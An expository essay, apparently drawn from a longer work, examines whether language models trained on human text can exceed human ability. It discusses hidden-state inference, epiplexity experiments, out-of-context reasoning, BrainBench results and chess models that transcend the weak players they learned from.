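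Predicting mistakes is a better example of how prediction can take more ability than writing. Yudkowsky distinguishes making an error from foreseeing it, and compares the predictor to an actress who can portray someone's errors without being prone to them. Suppose a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and so writes 52 − 38 = 26. The pupil needs only the faulty method to make this error. Now suppose the pupil uses the faulty method half the time and the correct one the other half. The best prediction then gives 26 and 14 a probability of one half each, and a predictor must know both methods to work this out.

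Kulveit distinguished systematic errors like this one from random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to carry out the same faulty process. Predicting exactly when someone will make a random slip is more like predicting lottery numbers. So for most errors, the loss rewards a predictor for knowing which mistakes people make and how often, but not for foreseeing each one.

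### The author's hidden state

All these cases have the same structure. The author has something in mind that the text doesn't reveal, or hasn't revealed yet, such as a plan, a pair of primes, a fact or a mood. One can call this the author's hidden state and write it as z. An author who knows z only has to produce words that fit it. The predictor doesn't know z and has to consider every value it might have:

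P(next token | text so far) = Σ_z P(z | text so far) × P(next token | text so far, z)

To compute the first factor, the predictor has to infer from the text how likely each z is. The author doesn't have to do this and only has to continue the text given z, which is the second factor. In the prime case, z is the pair of primes in the order the author picked them. Before the product appears, there are 600 possible ordered pairs, and afterwards there are two.

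*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an example from a 2019 talk by Sutskever, a murder mystery that at some point reveals the criminal's name. A model that can predict the name must have worked out who did it from the evidence. Finzi and colleagues add that the mystery's author need not have made that inference, since she may have chosen the murderer first and built the story around the choice.

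Solving the mystery lowers the loss only slightly. With four equally plausible suspects, a reader who has understood nothing has a loss of 2 bits on the name, while one who is 90 per cent sure of the right suspect has a loss of 0.15 bits. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, that difference lowers the average loss by about 0.00002 bits per token, so one such inference would have little effect on training. Training would more strongly favour the underlying skill of tracking motives and opportunities, because that skill also helps predict dialogue, plot and many other books.

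A predictor only has to infer the parts of the hidden state that affect the next token. Most sentences in a murder mystery, for example, would be much the same whoever the murderer was. But where the state does matter, inferring it can be harder than acting on it. Yudkowsky thinks that working out exactly who is speaking, in enough detail to predict an invented word, is noticeably harder than saying the word. He compares this to predicting how a flint handaxe will chip, which nobody does by having a general ability to be any handaxe and then choosing which one to be.

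The hidden cause of a text may also lie outside the author's mind. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives an example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which doctors record the course of a disease that none of them understands.

### When no feasible predictor can earn the reward

Large primes suggest that the loss can reward an ability that no real system could have, and pseudorandom sequences show this exactly. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that expands a small random number, called the seed, into a much longer sequence. Suppose an author generates a million bits from a 128-bit seed and posts the bits online. Anyone who has the seed can compute every bit with certainty.

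The seed is the only source of randomness, so the entropy of the whole sequence is at most 128 bits, or about 0.0001 bits per symbol. A predictor with unlimited computing power could come close to that by running the generator on every possible seed and discarding those whose output disagreed with the sequence so far. Soon after 128 symbols there would usually be one seed left, and the predictor would get every later symbol right. But there are about 3 × 10³⁸ seeds, and trying them all at a trillion per second would take around 10¹⁹ years.

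Finzi and colleagues prove a theorem about predictors whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. On the output of a secure generator, the best such predictor has almost the same loss as it would on coin flips, which is about a million bits for this sequence. The theorem describes what happens as seeds and sequences get longer. It assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers rely on but nobody has proved.

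The entropy floor therefore applies to a predictor with unlimited computing power, and the lowest loss a real model can reach may be far above it. In this example, inferring the seed would reduce the loss by nearly a million bits, but no network will achieve any of that reduction. The attempt won't give a network any lesser ability either, because the best feasible model of the sequence just assigns equal probability to 0 and 1 for each bit, and a network can learn that almost at once.

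### Is predicting text harder than being human?

Yudkowsky went further at the end of his post, calling it "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs train on "is harder than being an actual human". He concluded that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do.

Kulveit objected the next day. He agreed that predicting internet text does not imply a limit at human intelligence, but thought the comparison with being human was wrong, because human brains also learn partly by predicting their sensory input. Doing this perfectly would be about as hard as predicting text perfectly, since either would require understanding nearly everything understandable in the observable universe. His example of a human brain modelling the sources of its data is a friend whose analysis of particle collisions contributed to the detection of the Higgs boson.

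So neither task is clearly harder if one compares perfect performance on both. Actual performance doesn't give a ranking either. According to a follow-up comment in the same thread, humans and GPT-4 can each do their own task at their own level and would fail at the other's. Similarly, a phone can store a random 50,000-digit number and a person can't, but this doesn't make the phone more intelligent. Yudkowsky's sentence seems to compare perfect text prediction with ordinary human performance.

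Kulveit also argued that the difficulty of a task is very little evidence about the system that attempts it. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, which is impossible, and nobody judges their intelligence by this. Christiano made a similar point with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program can ignore the encrypted message and win a third of its games, which is not impressive.

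Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. In a later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one commenter accused him of defending a bold claim by retreating to a safe one. Another read the post as being about whether the loss still pushes a model to improve once it reaches human ability, with examples where it clearly does. A reply, evidently from Yudkowsky, confirmed this as "my intended reading". The critic in that exchange said they had never disputed this broader argument, only the reasoning in the sentences about being human.

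The narrow version of the claim holds, and it is enough to refute the argument it was aimed at. If an average reader loses 4.6 bits where a loss of 1 is possible, a model with that reader's ability can still improve, even though the author could not factor either. But as one commenter noted, almost any task leaves room for improvement beyond human level, including chess and calculating the digits of pi. This alone doesn't tell us how far a given system will get. A model can gain ability in this way only if some method of prediction fits within its computing limits and lowers the loss enough for training to find it. Factoring small numbers plausibly meets both conditions, but inferring the seed of a secure random number generator would take more computation than the model has.

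The claim that GPTs would not think like humans needs separate evidence. Kulveit argued that limits on data and computing could make a model think more like humans or less like them. Christiano expected very unhuman thinking in the long run, but asked how much of a model's useful thinking at present comes from copying people. One could ask a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, or to predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the second method gives better answers, the model has learned useful steps of reasoning by copying people. Christiano thought each method was better in some ways, since a model also has much unspoken knowledge about how news stories go.

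Better prediction does not automatically mean better performance. A commenter called titotal imagined a GPT trained on every human chess game. It would need a brilliant understanding of chess to predict the world champion Magnus Carlsen, but it would also put effort into modelling his psychology, and titotal expected the chess program Stockfish to beat it easily.

### Can a model learn more structure than its source contains?

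Finzi and colleagues argue that any learner with limited computing power can learn more from data than just the program that generated it. They describe the opposite view as common, and it is a mathematical version of the ceiling argument. The process that generated the data is a perfect model of itself, so no other model can have a lower expected loss. If that process is a short program, a model seems to have nothing to learn beyond it. Finzi and colleagues note that this view could lead someone to believe that models trained on human data can't surpass human intelligence.

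To test this, they needed a way to measure how much a model has learned, and log loss measures only how much uncertainty is left. They define a quantity called epiplexity as follows. Take all the programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T. For each program P, add its own length in bits to its expected loss on the whole dataset X:

total = length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X))

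The program with the smallest total is the best model for that time limit. Its length is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that the learner can find. Its expected loss is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the learner. Coin flips, an endlessly repeated pattern, and the output of a secure pseudorandom generator all have low epiplexity, because a very short program describes each of them as well as any program can within the time limit.

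Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods adds up how far the loss is above its final value during training. If the losses on five successive examples are 8, 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits, the estimate is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 bits. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) gives the intuition. The sum is small for trivial data, because the loss falls at once, and for noise, because the loss never falls. It is large when the loss keeps falling for a long time. This method isn't rigorous, and it typically gives values several times larger than the stricter method, which trains one network on samples from another. However, the two methods largely agree on which datasets have more structure.

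Most of the experiments use cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At each step, a fixed rule sets every cell based on its previous value and those of its two neighbours. All 256 possible rules are very short. The researchers trained language models to predict the result of applying a rule 48 times to a random row of 64 cells. The models quickly learned to predict rule 15 almost perfectly. They made no progress on rule 30, as if the result were random. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly, and the measured epiplexity was high. So the length of a program is a poor guide to how much there is to learn from its output.

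The next experiment imitated an author with a hidden state. A program took a random row of 32 cells and applied rule 30 four times. The model received the starting row with some cells removed and had to predict the result. If three cells are missing, there are eight possible starting rows. A predictor can work forward from all eight and rule out candidates as the result appears, one cell at a time. Its total loss will be 3 bits, the lowest possible. The program that made the data didn't have to do this, because it had the whole row.

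The models reached the floor, and the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of missing cells. We would expect this growth if the models were checking every candidate, but the researchers inferred that they were from the training curves and did not look inside the networks. Epiplexity rose as the researchers hid more cells, at least for the numbers they tested.

A second version was easier to solve. The researchers generated sequences of 512 symbols, using a table that gave the probability of each of eight symbols after each of the others. They showed the model the table with some entries removed, followed by the sequence. The model could look up the remaining probabilities, but it had to estimate the missing ones by counting how often one symbol followed another. Its final loss matched the best possible from combining the two methods. It learned the lookup first and the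 counting later. Epiplexity was highest when only part of the table was missing, because the model then needed both methods. The model had learned a counting procedure that the program generating the data did not contain.

These examples are small, but they refute the general principle. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no fixed limit on how much more structure a model may need than the program that generated its data, but they have not proved this.

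A model that has learned more structure is not always more capable, as another experiment shows. The researchers applied rule 54 for 64 steps and compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that wrote out every fourth row. At first, the direct models did better, and their epiplexity rose with computing power. They were probably learning the patterns that move across the rows and what happens when these collide. Past a certain amount of computing power, the models that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. They had probably learned the simple rule itself and applied it repeatedly. The extra structure had been a substitute for computation that the weaker models could not carry out. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be rare with natural data, where simulating the underlying physics is infeasible.

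Sometimes, though, the extra structure is useful for other tasks. The researchers trained models on chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, so predicting the position only required following the moves. The other gave the position first, so the model had to predict moves that would lead to it. This second format was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity, except at small amounts of computing, where the gap vanished. After further training on new tasks, models from both formats solved chess puzzles equally well, but those that had seen the position first were significantly better at judging which side was ahead. They seem to have learned more about chess because, as with the primes, putting the result first made the text harder to predict.

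Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) supports this with experiments on an approximate version of the measure, in which training a network to extract more structure did not always make what it learned more useful for later tasks.

Extending these results to human authors is also a large step. The generating programs were a few lines long, so a model could easily come to contain more structure than they did. A human brain contains vastly more structure than rule 30, and nobody has measured how much a model would need to predict what a person writes.

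## What can a model learn from human text that none of its authors knew?

A model can learn things from human text that none of its authors knew, because people often record events they neither control nor understand. Suppose a country priest keeps a diary for forty years, noting the weather every day and the date he sees the first swallow each spring. He may never notice that the swallows come earlier after a mild March. A model that learns this will predict the dates in the diary better, so training rewards it for finding a pattern the priest missed.

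### Text that records the world

*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a hypothetical future GPT, makes a general argument from cases like this against the view that a model of human text never needs knowledge that people lack. According to this view, if people wrote all the text on the internet, a model could predict it by modelling those people. For example, nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it isn't in the text and the model wouldn't need to know it. The same would be true of proofs that no mathematician can find.

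The post argues that a perfect model of the text would have to model everything that produces it, including the world as well as the writers. Its example is a collection of games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. A person may have typed the games onto a website, but that person's chess skill has no effect on the moves.

Suppose each move is one token and a position has 30 legal moves. A model that knows only the rules has a loss of about 4.9 bits per move. One that can narrow the choice to three equally likely moves has a loss of 1.6 bits, and one that can work out what Stockfish will play has a loss close to zero. Over a game of 80 moves a side, going from 1.6 bits per move to almost zero reduces the total loss by about 250 bits. Anyone could then use such a model as a strong chess engine by showing it the start of a Stockfish game and playing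 whatever move it predicts next.

The post argues that if a model fails to learn superhuman chess, the reason won't be that humans wrote its training text. It does not claim that any GPT could learn to play this well. Stockfish examines an enormous number of positions before each move, while a network has to predict the move in a single forward pass, so a real model might manage only a rough approximation.

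Commenters on the post also suggested the results sections of scientific papers, since researchers who could predict their results would not have needed to run the experiment. Another suggestion was share price records, where a loss of zero would take extraordinary ability. But prices also depend on news that hasn't happened yet, so their entropy floor is probably high.

### If only people's own ideas were left

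Suppose the training text contained no engine games, measurements, prices or experimental results, only what people of limited ability thought up themselves, such as stories, opinions and their own chess games. The Stockfish argument would no longer apply, because a model gains nothing by predicting a move that no player in the data would find, even if the rules of chess make it the best move. The model might still play better than its sources by averaging out their separate mistakes, as a majority vote does, but it would not be copying a stronger player.

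In practice nobody could remove the world from human writing so completely. A novelist who has never studied the climate still writes snow into January scenes. Writers are also part of the world, and they don't fully understand themselves. Most people follow rules of grammar they couldn't state, and a model can learn those rules from what they write.

A model can come to know more than any one author by pooling what many specialists know, by inferring a fact from hints in separate documents, or by learning regularities of the world from records like the priest's diary. Removing the records would largely prevent it from learning these regularities, but it could still pool knowledge and infer facts.

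Pooling is the simplest case. Human experts specialise, and a model can learn from all of them, but somebody already knew each fact it learns this way. By combining facts from different authors, the model can also learn things that none of them knew. Suppose one paper reports that a drug raises the level of a certain hormone, and another, by people who have never heard of the drug, reports that the hormone disturbs sleep. A reader of both can guess that the drug disturbs sleep, which neither group of authors knew.

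### Facts that no document states

During training, a model sees documents separately and doesn't write out any reasoning, whereas a person can read two papers side by side and reason about them openly. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model can still combine hints from different documents.

In their clearest experiment, they invented labels such as "City 50337" for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They then trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that already knew a good deal of geography, further on statements of each labelled city's distance and direction from known cities. One document might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres, which places the city on a circle around Sydney. A second distance usually narrows the location to the two points where the circles cross, and a third usually rules out one of them. None of the training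 documents named the hidden cities or included questions about their identity.

The researchers trained ten copies of the model in this way, each on about 5,000 statements per city. When asked which city a label stood for, the models named it correctly 56 per cent of the time on average. A model that had worked out the five cities but not which label belonged to each would be right about a fifth of the time. The models could also use what they had inferred. When asked to pick a food commonly eaten in the hidden city, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the wrong answers, they gave the right one an average probability of 57 per cent. To answer, a model had to get from the label to a country and then to a dish without writing out the steps.

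Several precautions make it unlikely that the models had memorised the answers. The labels were random numbers. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, so no nearby city revealed its location, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that they would not match figures from earlier training. In a similar task, models saw single inputs and outputs of unnamed mathematical functions and then had to write the definitions, which they did successfully for most of the simple functions. Since a model might have seen functions like x + 14 many times before, the researchers also tried random constants of up to 1,000, and the models still did well on functions such as x + 883.

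Another task needed evidence from many more documents. The researchers trained the models on the results of coin flips, then asked them how biased each coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90 per cent confidence whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. The models often gave wrong answers, but those trained on the 80 per cent coin consistently gave "80 per cent" a higher probability. The researchers could tell from these probabilities which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4, its larger successor.

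Treutlein and colleagues checked whether the models recalled their training examples during the test and only then worked out the answer. They put up to 200 of the training documents directly into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, which essentially failed on the cities and the coins. The trained models therefore probably formed the conclusion during training. The comparison does not show that training is generally the better way to combine evidence, because the researchers chose tasks on which training would do well and did not let the prompted model reason step by step.

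The experiment is also easier than discovery in several respects. The researchers knew the answers, the model had already learned where Paris was, and the training data consisted almost entirely of relevant hints, whereas most ordinary training text is irrelevant to any given question. Even so, the results were unreliable. When the training examples came from a mixture of two functions and the text named neither, the models beat the baseline but still did poorly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which both were tested, which suggests that the ability grows with scale, although the two models may differ in other ways.

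*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends the finding by studying whether models use facts from earlier training to explain later examples. It describes work by Betley and colleagues (2025) in which models could describe the behaviour they were being trained to display. It also discusses experiments in which some sources in the training data made claims that fitted later examples and others made claims that conflicted with them. The models came to absorb more from the sources that fitted. Weighing sources this way matters for a model of the internet, where authors contradict one another and the unreliable ones aren't labelled.

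### What a text gives away about its author

These tasks used artificial data, but hints in ordinary writing can be just as indirect. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make this manoeuvre, although the writer did not intend to reveal it.

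To measure this ability, the researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles and labelled eight traits by hand, including age, location, income and place of birth. They tested the models on the 1,066 labels they were at least quite certain about. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5 per cent of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2 per cent of the time. Its first guess at location was right 86 per cent of the time, even though it had no list of places to choose from.

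These figures can't show that GPT-4 was better than people, because the correct answers were human judgements, not facts confirmed by the Reddit users. But there is some evidence that GPT-4 needed less information. The human labellers could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web for harder cases, while GPT-4 was given only the text. For 51 of the labels, people had relied on the forum's name, which might be the name of a city, and GPT-4 inferred many of these labels from the comments alone.

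Memorisation does not seem to explain the result. A check for it found only a few common web addresses and quotations. In another test, the researchers used a commercial tool to remove the places, ages, dates, organisations and similar details it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 to 55 per cent, so direct mentions had helped a great deal, but it could often still infer the place from regional slang and other clues. The problem remains, and *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), which looks for defences, adapts the same prompt to simulate the attack.

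The model in Staab and colleagues' study inferred a part of each writer's hidden state that the writer already knew, since people generally know where they live. But a model can use such clues even when the writer doesn't know what they indicate. If an illness affected people's word choice before anyone diagnosed it, a model could in principle learn to recognise it from writing by people who did not yet know they were ill.

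### Predicting results before they are published

New scientific results are a more direct test, because nobody who wrote the earlier literature had seen them. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) compared models with neuroscientists on a test called BrainBench, which used abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. For each abstract, an expert wrote a second version that kept the background and methods but changed the main result, for instance by swapping the roles of two brain regions or turning a decrease into an increase. The altered version had to stay coherent, so that only knowledge of neuroscience would reveal which version was real.

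There were 200 such pairs. The 171 human participants, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, picked the real abstract 63.4 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Counting only the fifth of participants who claimed the most expertise on each pair raised this to 66.2 per cent. The researchers calculated each model's perplexity on both versions and counted the less surprising one as its choice, without asking it any questions. By this measure, the models averaged 81.4 per cent, and every model in the main comparison beat the human average. Models with seven billion parameters did about as well as larger ones, and base models did better than versions further trained for conversation.

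The models might have seen the abstracts before, or earlier drafts of the same papers. Luo and colleagues first checked for memorisation by looking for passages that ordinary compression software can't shrink much but a model predicts well. The Gettysburg Address fit this pattern, but BrainBench didn't. Neither did scientific articles that were definitely in some models' training data, so the check can detect a speech that a model has read thousands of times, but perhaps not a paper it has read once. Two other checks are more convincing. The models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, although the earlier papers had had more time to leak into training data. And a small model that the researchers trained from scratch on published neuroscience, without the test items or any preprints, also beat the experts.

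The models might also have found the answer from traces that people left in the wording when they altered the abstracts. If so, the changed sentences alone should have been enough. The models did much worse when they saw only those sentences, so they were using the background and methods too. They also did worse when the researchers replaced some of the surrounding sentences with others from the same subfield. But the scientists who wrote the abstract already knew their result, and might have framed the opening sentences to lead up to it. A model could pick up such hints without being able to predict the result from the experimental design alone. The human experts read the same opening sentences, so these hints don't make the comparison unfair, but they make the task less like forecasting an experiment that nobody has run.

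It is also unclear what the models have learned. The difficulty of items for people and for models had a correlation of only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. So the models probably don't just reason as the experts do with fewer mistakes. Luo and colleagues suspect that results in neuroscience depend on many noisy signals, spread across a literature too large for anyone to read in a lifetime. A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), found that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench. It concluded that language models are general pattern learners that don't need text in the order humans read it. The order should make no difference to an ideal model's total loss, as with the primes and their product.

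Some of the patterns may reflect what journals choose to publish more than how the brain works. If journals prefer positive findings, a model that has learned this will tend to choose the positive version of an abstract, and will often be right about what the journal printed even when the finding is false. BrainBench is therefore good evidence that models can learn regularities from the literature that individual experts have missed, but it doesn't show that all of those regularities are facts about neuroscience.

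### Is the world itself the limit?

Janus, who introduced the idea of the model as a simulator, made the broadest claim about what such learning could achieve. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* quotes Janus as writing that what a dataset can teach is limited by "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by" the sum of its examples, not by the most capable example. "Conditional structure" here means how likely each thing is, given everything else.

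Suppose a hundred lost tourists in Venice each write down the route they took from the railway station to St Mark's Square, and none of them took the shortest one. Someone who read all the accounts could learn which streets and bridges connect, and work out a shorter route than any of the tourists found.

Janus added that extracting this knowledge may not be easy, and a model that has it will not necessarily put it in an answer, so a user may also need the right prompt. A more basic difficulty, even for a predictor with unlimited computing power, is that many different worlds could have produced the same text.

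Suppose a thousand diary entries record whether the writer drank herbal tea in the evening and whether they slept well. The writers slept well on 70 per cent of nights with tea and 40 per cent of nights without it. Tea may help people sleep. Or tea may do nothing, and people may be more likely both to make tea and to sleep well after a calm day. The writers never mention whether the day was calm. The table shows how calm days alone could produce these percentages.

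| Kind of day (not recorded) | Nights with tea | Slept well | Nights without tea | Slept well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 400 | 320 (80%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Stressful | 100 | 30 (30%) | 400 | 120 (30%) |
| All nights | 500 | 350 (70%) | 500 | 200 (40%) |

In the first two rows, tea makes no difference. The diaries contain only the information in the last row, and both explanations fit it exactly. Whether a model learns the tea explanation or the calm-day explanation, its loss when predicting whether a writer slept well will be about 0.93 bits. That is the entropy floor for these diaries, so training does not favor either explanation. A million more entries of the same kind would not help distinguish them, because they would only make the estimates of 70 and 40 per cent more precise.

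The two explanations predict different results if someone intervenes. If everyone drinks tea every evening, people will sleep well on 70 per cent of nights under the first explanation, and on 55 per cent, the same as before, under the second. Researchers could decide between the explanations by tossing a coin each evening to choose who gets tea. The coin toss doesn't depend on the kind of day, so if the hidden cause is responsible, both groups will sleep well on 55 per cent of nights.

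A perfect predictor therefore only has to model some process that would produce the same text, so the claim that it must model the entire process behind the text is too strong. This doesn't affect the results on hidden cities, because Treutlein and colleagues designed those tasks so that the evidence pointed to one answer. With real questions, the evidence often fits more than one. An ideal reasoner with only the diaries would divide its belief between tea and calm days, and further reasoning would not help it decide between them.

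The objection applies less to human text as a whole, which is much richer than these diaries. If some writers mention their day at work, a model can compare calm evenings with and without tea and find that the difference disappears. Text also contains the results of many experiments, from clinical trials to failed recipes, and a model can learn about causes from those without running any itself. The difficulty is greatest when nobody has tested a question and the text leaves out the relevant cause.

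The two examples of missing knowledge in the GPT-N post differ in whether existing text contains enough information to work them out. Whether a proof of a hard theorem is valid depends only on axioms and rules that are already in textbooks, so a model that can't find one lacks computing power or skill, not information. The genome of the next pandemic virus may depend on mutations that haven't happened yet. No amount of skill at predicting existing text could recover it with confidence, because the text doesn't contain enough information.

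## Can a model trained on weak players beat all of them?

A model trained only on the games of weak chess players can play better than any of them. This works only if the players tend to make different mistakes and the model is set to choose its most likely moves. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on games between people rated no higher than 1000, and it played at a rating of around 1500.

To define transcendence, the researchers give each possible answer y to a question x a reward r(x, y). In chess, x is a position, y is a move and the reward could be the chance of winning after that move. The score R of an expert, or of a model, is the average reward of its answers over a set of test questions. A model transcends its k experts if

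R(model) > max R(expert i), for i from 1 to k

To transcend the experts it learned from, a model only has to beat the best single expert on the test as a whole. A model that comes second to a lawyer on law and second to a doctor on medicine can still outscore both on a mixed test, because each of them does badly on the other subject. On a test about law alone, the same model would score below the lawyer.

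### Why faithful imitation only reaches the average

A four-step proof shows that a perfect imitator can't transcend its experts at a temperature of 1. Let fᵢ(y|x) be the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x.

1. Each question in the training data goes to one of the k experts, picked at random. So answer y follows question x with probability f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x).
2. Log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, so the perfect imitator learns exactly f̄.
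3. The imitator's expected reward on x is Σ_y f̄(y|x) r(x, y). Substituting the formula from step 1 gives (1/k) Σᵢ Σ_y fᵢ(y|x) r(x, y), which is the average of the experts' expected rewards on x.
4. This holds for every question, so the imitator's score on the whole test is the average of the experts' scores. An average can't be higher than the highest score in it.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, so a bigger network or more games would not change the result. Transcendence becomes possible at a lower temperature, or if some experts answer a question more often than others, so that their weights on it are not all 1/k. It also becomes possible if the context shows which expert the model is imitating, so that the model can weight the experts accordingly.

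### Low temperature as a vote

Suppose three players face the same positions, and in each position two of them find the right move and the third makes a mistake. If they take turns making the mistake, each player is right two thirds of the time. A model that imitates them perfectly gives the right move a probability of 2/3 and the mistake 1/3, so at a temperature of 1 it is also right two thirds of the time.

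At a temperature of 0.5, the usual formula squares both probabilities and rescales them, which raises the right move to 80 per cent. At 0.25 it reaches 94 per cent, and close to zero the model plays the right move every time. The model has learned only which moves are common, but in this example the most common move is always the right one.

Sampling at a very low temperature works like a vote, because the model plays the move with the most support among the players, even if that support is less than half. Suppose two players each play the right move 40 per cent of the time, and each has one bad move, different from the other's, that they play the rest of the time. A model trained equally on both gives the right move a probability of 40 per cent and each bad move 30 per cent. At a temperature near zero, it always plays the right move, although each player is wrong 60 per cent of the time.

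Zhang and colleagues prove that always choosing the likeliest answer beats the best expert if and only if sampling at every temperature below some threshold does too. Before rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1, they replace each probability p with e^(p/τ), where τ is the temperature, instead of the standard p^(1/τ). At τ = 1 the standard formula changes nothing, but theirs would turn the kettle story's probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 into about 0.39, 0.30 and 0.30. The argument works with either formula, because as τ approaches zero both put all the probability on the likeliest answer, or divide it equally between answers that tie for likeliest.

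A model trained on a single weak player can beat that player. Suppose the player chooses the best move one time in ten and otherwise picks a legal move at random. In a position with 30 legal moves and one best move, the best move has a probability of 13 per cent and each of the others has 3 per cent. A model that learns these probabilities and always plays the most likely move will play perfectly.

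Another proof covers specialists who each know one kind of position and guess at random in the rest. With five such specialists and 30 legal moves, the right move gets about 23 per cent of the vote and each wrong move gets less than 3. The right move wins because one specialist knows it and the others spread their guesses across all 30 moves.

### When the players share a mistake

In all these examples, the players' mistakes are random or differ from player to player. Suppose that all three players find the right move in half of the positions, and that in the other half two of them fall for the same trap. If they take turns avoiding the trap, each player is right two thirds of the time. But in the positions with a trap, the players choose the losing move twice as often as the right one, so a model at low temperature always plays the losing move there and is right only half the time overall.

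| How the players err | Each player's score | Model at temperature 1 | Model near temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player errs in each position, in turn | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three make the same mistake in a third of positions | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Two of the three make the same mistake in half of positions | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

In the last case, the vote makes the model worse than every player it learned from. Adding more players who fall for the same traps would not help.

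Chess players share mistakes. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* (Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues) shows a position with a tempting but wrong pawn move, b6, which the Maia networks predict people stop playing at a rating of around 1500. A vote among players below that level would choose b6. Even terrible blunders are partly predictable rather than random. According to CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group behind Maia, the networks predicted the exact move in over a quarter of them, so the blunder was the move they rated most likely in those positions.

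The same problem arises when someone draws many complete answers from one model and keeps the most common. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026), which adapts training to this method, notes that the method succeeds only when the right answer is the most common one, and that the chance of this is exponentially small when the model rarely gives the right answer. If a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60 per cent, the most common of 101 answers is right only about 2 per cent of the time. Voting can therefore help or harm, depending on how people's mistakes are distributed, and finding out which it does for real players takes an experiment.

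### Training on games with a rating cap

Zhang and colleagues trained three 50-million-parameter networks on games from Lichess, a free chess site, drawn from a collection of about a billion games from January to October 2023. They named each network after the highest player rating in its training data. ChessFormer 1000 was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and the other two were ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500.

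The networks learned to predict the next character in the text of each game, from a set of 32 characters. The text included the moves and the result, but not the ratings, the board or the rules.

To measure playing strength, the researchers had each model play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, which they had rated at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 by playing them against Maia bots on Lichess. A ChessFormer lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. If anything, this rule puts low temperatures at a disadvantage, because a model that nearly always picks its most likely move will tend to repeat an illegal one.

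At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. They surpassed the players in their data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. ChessFormer 1500 did not surpass its players. Elsewhere the paper rates ChessFormer 1000 at about 1450, which is still a very large improvement. By the standard rating formula, a player with a 450-point lead can expect to score about 93 per cent, counting a draw as half a win.

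The measurement has some weaknesses. The models did not play people, so their ratings depend on those of Stockfish and the Maia bots. A cap on rating also isn't quite a cap on ability, since some players rated below 1000 were probably improving fast and already better than their rating. But these problems are unlikely to account for a gap of 450 points.

It is less clear that the model literally takes a vote. After about move 15, nearly every position in the data is unique, so the model has only one recorded move to learn from. It has to treat similar positions alike, which in effect lets players vote on positions they never reached. In a map of the network's internal representations, positions with similar chances of winning tended to lie close together. This suggests that the network generalises sensibly, but it does not show how the network picks a move.

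The model also chooses one character at a time rather than a whole move. Suppose three knight moves each have a 15 per cent probability, a queen move has 30 per cent, and the other pieces share the rest. The queen move is the most likely move, but the most likely first character is N, for knight, with 45 per cent. At low temperature the model therefore plays a knight move that only 15 per cent of players would choose. Similarly, in ordinary prose, if people phrase the right answer in many ways and a wrong answer in only one, the model may give the wrong answer.

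Even so, lower temperatures also improved accuracy when Zhang and colleagues tested language models of 163 million to 7 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. This suggests that removing noise is useful outside chess, but it isn't evidence of transcendence, because they didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training text.

### Which moves improved

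The researchers took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played at a temperature of 0.001 against the lowest level of Stockfish. For each move the model made, they sampled 100 alternatives at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each alternative.

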